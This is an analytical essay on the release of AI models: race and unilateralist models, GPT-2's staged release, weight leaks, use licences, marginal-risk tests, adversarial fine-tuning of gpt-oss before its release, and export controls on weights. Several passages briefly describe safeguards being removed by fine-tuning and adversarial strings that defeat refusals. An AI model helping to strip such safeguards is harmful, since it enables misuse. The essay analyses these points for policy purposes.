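When both capabilities are public, the choice of safety level depends only on the gap between them. The weaker team can overtake the leader by setting its safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than the gap. With *e* = 1 it will do this if it can, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to match the gap, so that the weaker team could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas.

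| Capabilities of the two teams | Teams know neither | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's capability makes a lopsided race safer and a close race much more dangerous, and in this example the added danger outweighs the added safety. Armstrong and his co-authors called this an information hazard. But the result depends on the numbers chosen. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, which makes cutting corners count for more relative to skill, the chance of disaster falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when both capabilities are public.

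Less enmity always lowers the risk. In the original example, halving *e* reduces the 33 and 42 per cent averages to 19 and 23 per cent. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, the three averages in the bottom row become 60, 67 and 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams and merging them where possible.

For a developer with a finished AI model, "precautions" could mean months of testing or a period of restricted release, and "information" could mean an announcement. On that reading, the race model implies that a developer has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability when a rival is close behind. But the race model assumes that the winner takes everything and the loser does no harm, and neither is true of companies that sell competing AI models.

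### Races with some luck in them

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, a team's chance of beating its rival depends on how far ahead it is and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

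This changes the result about information. In the plotted case, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, discovering that a race is lopsided helps more than discovering that it is close hurts. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but a company that tests its models can hardly remain ignorant.

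Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, which is closer to a world where several companies release models. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each is only partly responsible for the outcome and gains less from its own care. When neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, safety can fall by up to half.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 American ones. The case fits the theory, but Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose it after developing the theory, and they admit that *m* is hard to measure.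 Nobody could have used the equations to predict in 2019 whether an announcement by OpenAI would make things safer.

Related work looked at how the laggard, the side that is behind, will act. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* adds a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides gain enough from this bargain to keep it without enforcement.

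### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning developers can also release too much when they are not racing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose ten developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the probability that at least one releases is about 65 per cent.

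The chance that at least one developer errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is each developer's chance of error and *N* is the number of developers. If *p* is 10 per cent, this chance is 19 per cent with two developers and 88 per cent with twenty. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, much as the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

Real developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their errors are probably not independent. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance would be only 10 per cent, so the real figure should lie between 10 and 65 per cent. But the calculation leaves out self-interest, and a company that expects to make money from a release will be quicker to judge it safe.

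Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each member of the group becomes less willing to act alone. They described several ways of following it:

- Members can share their evidence and reasoning, though sometimes the evidence is the very thing they are deciding whether to disclose.
- A member can ask what it would believe if it learned that everyone else had decided against acting, since only then does its own decision change anything. In one worked example, a lone agent should act if it estimates the value of acting at anything above zero, while one of four should wait for an estimate above 1.
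- The group can leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. A member who cannot arrange a vote can imagine one and follow the likely result.

Voting looks very effective against mistaken releases. If at least six of the ten developers must agree, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65 per cent to about one in 7,000. The same rule also blocks good disclosures. Suppose publishing something would help everyone, but each developer has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising this. If each acts alone, the chance of publication is more than 99 per cent, but under the six-vote rule it falls to 17 per cent.

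The best-known example of this objection comes from the 2016 paper itself. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have done more good than harm historically, and an essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. They answer that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped, whereas modern science rewards people for being first.

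It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, anyone who stopped working on the project because they thought it too dangerous is excluded. An AI laboratory that decided against building a model, for example, would have no vote on its release. And if each country decides by law for its own developers, the countries face the same problem the developers did, because the country most favourable to release will allow it.

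### Openness in the short run and the long run

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly to prevent a few people from controlling AI. One of them, Elon Musk, said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that whether openness would have good effects depended on how far ahead one looked.

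He thought nearly any kind of openness was beneficial in the short run, because many people can use the same software or idea at little extra cost, and companies that allow publication find it easier to hire good researchers. Over a longer period, rules that force companies to share might reduce their profits and therefore their research spending, although sharing also saves them from duplicating each other's work. He could not say which effect would be larger.

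His main worry was about the arrival of AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the leading developers will be closer together, and the one in front will find it harder to pause. Suppose making such a system controllable takes six more months of work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead must either skip it or let a possibly less careful rival go ahead. A safety measure that makes the system slower creates the same problem.

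However, openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself, and it lets outsiders look for dangers that a company's own staff would prefer to ignore. Bostrom therefore assessed each kind of openness separately. He favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify a race. He was most doubtful about sharing code and scientific results, at least in the final stages of development.

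A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and becoming secretive later. But Bostrom pointed out that a policy of openness the developer can reverse does not commit it to sharing anything when sharing matters. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern over the next few years, first publishing GPT-2 in steps and then keeping GPT-3 on its servers.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

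OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue it for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and the larger versions generally wrote better. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI said it would withhold the larger versions because people might use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

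| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing all four sizes |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and the code of a detector |

OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI spread the release over nine months to give itself time to study each model size before releasing the next, and the public time to become warier of what it read.

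OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions, after long negotiations over a non-commercial legal agreement. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked after someone had retrained the model on specialised text. The other two partners produced most of the evidence about misuse.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. For each size of the model, they picked the three or four most readable of 20 attempts and showed them to readers. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75 per cent, statistically about the same as real *Times* articles. Kreps and McCain then repeated the study with an automatic process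 instead of picking articles by hand. The difference between the two largest versions was smaller than the difference between the 355-million and 774-million versions, so the move to the largest version added less risk than the previous increase in size. Readers who noticed factual mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model's output was fairly consistent with the ideology of each collection. An existing detector missed most of these texts but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same source would be a good reason to suspect that the source was using machine-generated text.

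OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy, in a test that used equal numbers of human and machine texts. Its flags would be less reliable where machine text is rare. If one post in a hundred on a website came from a machine, and the detector were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, then among 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 machine posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false. Solaiman and colleagues therefore advised platforms to look at other signals too, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

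OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but little evidence of anyone trying. Those people showed limited technical understanding. The evidence from forums was weakest for the groups OpenAI was most worried about, since intelligence services and organised criminals do not usually make plans in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

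### The copies and the complaints

Withholding the weights did not stop others from replicating GPT-2. In the summer of 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his own replica. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, which is roughly the first remedy that Bostrom and his co-authors had proposed for the unilateralist's curse. Then in August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replica, built with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Leahy's restraint made no difference once someone else disagreed, as the curse predicts.

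OpenAI's lead time had therefore been about six months. It withheld its largest version for about ten more weeks, while anyone could download a similar model. By then other groups had built comparable models. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made Grover, which was designed to write fake news so that others could study the threat. The team shared the largest weights with researchers who asked, then published them some months later. The software company Salesforce published a model called CTRL in September.

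Some researchers thought OpenAI's warnings were mostly advertising. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from checking its work. Critics also noticed that OpenAI had briefed journalists before its announcement. The charge is hard to settle, because OpenAI got enormous publicity but also carried out the studies it had promised. Solaiman and her co-authors thought the press coverage had prompted people on the forums OpenAI monitored to start discussing misuse, though this discussion had declined by the middle of May.

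OpenAI said it released the full model in November because it had seen minimal evidence of misuse, it had found many useful applications, such as completing programmers' code, and others could now reproduce its results anyway. It concluded that staged release and partnerships would become more important as models improved, and it published a generic version of its legal agreement for others to copy. No one can know whether the delay prevented any harm. Little misuse appeared before November and little seems to have followed in the months after, so there may have been little to prevent.

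### Borrowing from software security

Critics of the delay mostly used arguments from software security. Gokaslan pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Grover's developers argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later defended publishing CTRL at once, he agreed that they were dangerous and said this was a reason for openness.

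In their 2020 warning against such borrowing, Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A scientific idea mainly helps skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who could not afford to train a model.

One of their examples of a weakness that is hard to patch was that people routinely identify each other by voice. In 2019, criminals exploited this to steal money by imitating a company's chief executive on the telephone. A detector might help, but somebody would have to run it on private calls, and attackers can train their systems to avoid it. Grover's developers found that once a detector had filtered out the fakes it could recognise, the remaining fakes were harder to detect.

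Grover's developers had also argued that a text generator was the best detector of its own output, which would be a strong reason to publish it. But OpenAI got its best results from a detector built on a different kind of model, one that could not write articles. A defender could have used that detector without anybody releasing the full GPT-2.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security. They considered only misuse, and said the general benefits of open science might still justify publishing. They relied on examples rather than measurements, and GPT-2 turned out to be a weak example of a dangerous publication.

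Shevlane and Dafoe's advice on competition is more debatable. They thought researchers should ignore the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, and instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. If everyone relied on that argument, everyone would publish, even where joint restraint would have worked. But a laboratory that follows the advice alone may lose the credit without keeping the secret, as Columbia did in 1939. The advice makes most sense for a laboratory that others are likely to copy, or where somebody is organising an agreement.

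### Guidance without enforcement

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried to coordinate how the field handled potentially harmful research. OpenAI contributed to its discussions during the GPT-2 release. In May 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It asked researchers to write about the possible harms of their work, research managers to consider those harms earlier, and conferences and journals to consider them in peer review.

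These recommendations were voluntary and relied on reviewers with much less power than Breit's committee had in 1940. An AI laboratory can bypass reviewers by posting a paper on its own website, or by selling a product and publishing nothing.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a large group of researchers led from Stanford University, proposes a firmer arrangement in which a neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access to a model. If the developer chooses, outside testers may worry that they will lose access next time if they write an unflattering report. A board would remove that worry, but the developer would still have to agree to delay the release while the testers worked.

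### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could do many tasks when given a few examples. In June, in a change from how it had handled GPT-2, OpenAI offered hosted access to people it picked from a waiting list. It said that it needed the income, that few outsiders could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who used the model to do harm.

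In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products, while everyone else had to send requests to OpenAI's servers. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, complained that this seemed the opposite of open. The licence limited how many companies held the weights, which probably made a leak less likely. But OpenAI had not chosen Microsoft for being unusually careful, and the companies did not publish the terms. The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences, by contrast, were open to many companies and prohibited particular uses.

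In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the general approach. Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them a copy. The developer has to limit what they can do with the system and stop them from getting around the limits by altering it or working out how it was built. Shevlane thought both were easier when the developer hosted the system.

In 2021, OpenAI discovered that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's maker, Latitude, to stop this. Latitude could act within days because every story passed through a server. Its new filter also blocked harmless stories, and players were angry to learn that staff might read their private stories.

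Hosted access did not stop competitors, but the cost of training slowed them down. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, offered hosted access to a model about the size of GPT-3 in August 2021, 14 months after OpenAI did the same with GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta began sharing the weights of another model of that size with researchers who applied for them. OpenAI's lead was much longer than it had been with GPT-2, probably because GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, which two students could not cover with free credits.

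Offering access to a model while withholding its weights also depends on keeping the weights secure. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI began offering hosted access to Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

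## Open weights, use licences and export rules for weights, 2022 to 2026

The leak of Stable Diffusion did Stability AI little harm, since the company was about to publish the weights anyway. Meta, however, wanted to control who got its model. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of text models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody posted a link to download the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan.

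Meta sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted the files or tools for fetching them, and some sites complied. But people were also copying the files directly from each other's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. A few days later, a Stanford group, which had obtained the weights legitimately, trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600.

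In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer permanently gives up the controls of hosted access when it releases weights. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but users can train the refusals away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Releasing an improved version later doesn't help much, because an attacker can keep using the old one.

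Two American senators wrote to Meta about the leak in June 2023. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including commercially, and relied on a licence to limit that use.

### What the licences forbid

The Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, were an early attempt to combine open weights with limits on use. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in July 2022, and Stable Diffusion followed in August. Stable Diffusion's licence lets people use, alter and sell the model but forbids uses including exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm others, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though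 Stability AI had no technical means of reaching a copy on somebody's own computer.

Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with licences of this kind by the end of 2023. The count shows how popular the wording was with developers, but not whether users obeyed it.

Meta wrote its own terms for Llama 2, including an acceptable-use policy that prohibits, among other things, weapons development, military uses, malicious code and fraud. A separate clause requires a company to ask Meta for a licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta may refuse for any reason. The threshold applies only to that month, so the clause restricts a few companies that were already very large but not a start-up that passes 700 million users later. Its purpose is clearly commercial, since large competitors were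 no more likely than anyone else to use Llama for crime.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, place no restrictions on use. They mainly require users to keep the copyright notice, and they disclaim liability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Z.ai later did the same with GLM-5.3.

There is very little evidence that AI companies enforce their terms of use. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley found many open violations. Companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order. A developer can suspend access only to a model it hosts. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta replied that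 the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model. The same month, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military use.

### Contract, copyright and patent

A patent holder can sue anyone who uses the invention without permission, even someone who never agreed to any terms. This lets patent holders enforce conditions such as the Broad Institute's ban on using CRISPR to edit human embryos for reproduction. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on contract or copyright instead.

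A contract binds the people who accept it. Somebody who clicks "agree" on Meta's website has probably accepted the licence, but somebody who gets the same file from a friend may not have. Copyright can still apply to the second person, because copying without a valid licence is infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the conditions of a free-software licence could be enforceable through copyright.

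But copyright may not protect weights. American copyright requires a human author, and a training program calculates the weights automatically. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a developer could use contract law to recover rights that copyright denies it. Even if copyright applies, breaching a ban on a particular use may have too little to do with copying to count as infringement. A rival that independently trains an equivalent model has copied nothing, so neither contract nor copyright restricts it.

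The licences may still do some good. A large company's lawyers will usually read the terms, and a website that hosts models can cite them when it removes something. The licences work best on users who have something to lose and would probably have avoided the worst of the prohibited uses anyway.

### The case against release and the case for it

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had served software well and was appropriate for most AI models, but they worried that its risks could outweigh its benefits for highly capable models that developers might soon build. Attackers could remove the safeguards, train the model further in a dangerous skill, or study the weights to find tricks that also work on closed models. Researchers had already shown the last of these in 2023, when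 they devised strings of text that defeated the safeguards of open models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT.

Seger and her co-authors then asked which benefits of openness depend on publishing weights. Outside researchers can examine a model through special hosted access, and a developer can pay people who find faults, as software companies do. They argued that giving outsiders a say in a company's decisions may spread power over AI more than giving them the weights. Another argument for waiting is that a developer can't withdraw published weights, but can release withheld ones later if the danger turns out to be small.

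These substitutes all depend on the developer's consent. A company can refuse access to a critic, raise its prices or withdraw a model that someone's research depends on. People who run the weights themselves can keep private data on their own machines and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They can also adapt a model to a language or task that its developer has no reason to support.

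Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the most influential argument on this side in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that warnings about open models should measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Most warnings, they said, had measured something else, though they did not claim that open models were harmless. Showing that a model can explain how to make a pathogen, for example, isn't enough if a library or a search engine can explain it equally well.

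### The marginal-risk test

Their framework has six steps. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how. Here, criminals without specialist skills would break into small firms' networks.
2. Establish the existing risk. Using other models and ready-made attack tools, such criminals would attempt 1,000 break-ins a month without the new release.
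3. Account for existing defences, which stop 800 of these. The baseline is therefore 200 successful break-ins.
4. Gather evidence of marginal risk. In a trial, people with the new model do better than people with only the existing tools, which suggests 230 successful break-ins.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. If firms used the same model to find and repair their own flaws, they could prevent 20 of the extra 30.
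6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The trial used students instead of criminals, and nobody knows how many small firms would bother.

The estimate is ten extra break-ins a month, to weigh against the benefits of release. It rises to 30 if the firms do nothing, so a large part of the argument is about step 5.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. Studies of biological weapons, for example, often lacked a comparison with what people could find on the internet. The evidence available in early 2024 suggested that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws. It was higher for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already made these much easier to produce and defences were weak. The test does not always favour release, but it tends to put the burden of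 proof on whoever wants to restrict a model, and the evidence they need is hard to collect before the harm happens.

It also has a weakness when developers apply it one after another. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than ten break-ins a month. Five developers each publish a model that adds exactly ten to the current baseline. All five pass, and monthly break-ins rise from 200 to 250. A single release that added 50 would have failed. The sixth developer then starts from a baseline of 250, which no regulator can lower by recalling the earlier models. (Better defences could lower it.)

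Fixing the baseline at 200 would stop the ratchet, but it would also lead to blocking models for little benefit. Once a model that adds 50 break-ins is freely available, blocking a second one just like it protects hardly anybody. The marginal-risk test is sensible for judging that second model but poor as a policy for all developers, since each can cite the others' releases to justify its own. Some AI companies' safety policies include a version of this reasoning, in clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model.

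The American government adopted the marginal approach in July 2024. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether to restrict open weights. The NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and be ready to act if one was crossed. This conclusion was defensible given the evidence in 2024, but if a government waits for proof that published weights have caused harm, it can apply what it learns only to later models.

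### Attacking the model before release

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. To gather evidence of the risks before the release, its researchers took the role of a well-funded attacker and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Eric Wallace and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

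The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, to train two versions. They trained one on tasks relevant to making a biological threat, with access to a web browser, and the other on security puzzles, in a setting where it could write and run code. They compared both with other open and closed models.

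The altered gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than existing open models, but it did not advance what was possible by much. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish.

This is a better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses, because attackers will modify it. But OpenAI judged its own product by its own threshold, although it did consult outside experts. Its researchers had only the methods of mid-2025, and attackers will be able to use later ones on the same weights. The comparison with existing open models is also a marginal-risk test, so it has the same problem that each release can raise the level of risk accepted for the next.

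In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so connecting it to a search engine might get around much of the protection.

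Filtering training data seems to suit biology better than computer security. A model can be useful to nearly everyone without detailed facts about pathogens, but finding security flaws draws on the general coding skill that customers pay for. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security-related material from the training data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned release of the weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

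Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This too is a marginal standard, and it is a loose one if the frontier includes closed models, because Moonshot could then publish a stronger model each time an American company improved a closed one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned computer chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A company would need a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 close allies.

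For a standard text model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was among the largest open models of its time, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

The rule exempted published weights of any size, as earlier export rules had exempted published research. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. Under the first exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them without one. The second exemption is easier to defend, because there is no point in restricting a model when a better one is free. But it wrote the ratchet into law, since a sufficiently powerful open release from any country would have shrunk the set of models the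 rule controlled.

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it burdensome and harmful to American innovation, so the control on weights was never tested. The export order of June 2026 was a much narrower use of the same kind of power, because it applied to one company's models.

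### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not better by a statistically significant margin. The gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older leader.

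Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

Other estimates compare particular models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed it. AISI tested its hacking skills on 70 separate tasks and on a group of simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

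| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, they asked again. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

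AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. At about that time, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that banning open models would be futile and that the existing Chinese ones did not seem capable of much damage. The second claim was soon out of date, because in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic thought nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing attack code.

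A company that withholds a dangerous capability should therefore plan on having months, probably four to seven for hacking, before attackers can download something similar. After that, defenders may still have the advantage of access to closed models several months newer than anything attackers can download.

Withholding might also lengthen the gap. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The White House claimed that Moonshot had done this with Anthropic's Fable, though some experts were sceptical. If distillation does matter, a company that limits who can use its model, or blocks its hacking functions, gives followers less to learn from. Nobody has measured this effect.

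### China's draft controls

Since the leading open models were now Chinese, China's government had more power than the US government over whether new ones appeared. SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* reported that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of misusing export controls in January 2025, after the Diffusion Rule restricted chips and "model parameters". On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

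Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, sets out the draft. It would ban exports of certain AI systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for some tools that find software flaws, and for the weights, source code and design of any large model that meets one of three tests:

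- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first threshold is the same as in the abandoned American rule. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and the largest had used about a fifth as much compute. The second threshold catches models that the first would miss. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula above, counting only the parameters in use, which is about an eighth of the compute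 threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models at or above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model, though the vague top-ten test might still catch it.

The draft would do little to stop open releases. It exempts technology already in the public domain, which in ChinaTalk's view gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Once they are final, publishing a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes a system in which such exports could go ahead upon registration, and quotes no detailed safety test for them. According to Akin's summary, automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so the ban on malicious-code systems could in principle block a release.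 It is unclear whether officials would apply that ban to a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

Under the draft, foreign customers could still use restricted models through hosted access without an export licence. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would require a licence, though it might be automatic if the Chinese company owned the servers. These terms are consistent with wanting to protect trade secrets as well as prevent misuse, and ChinaTalk sees both motives in the draft.

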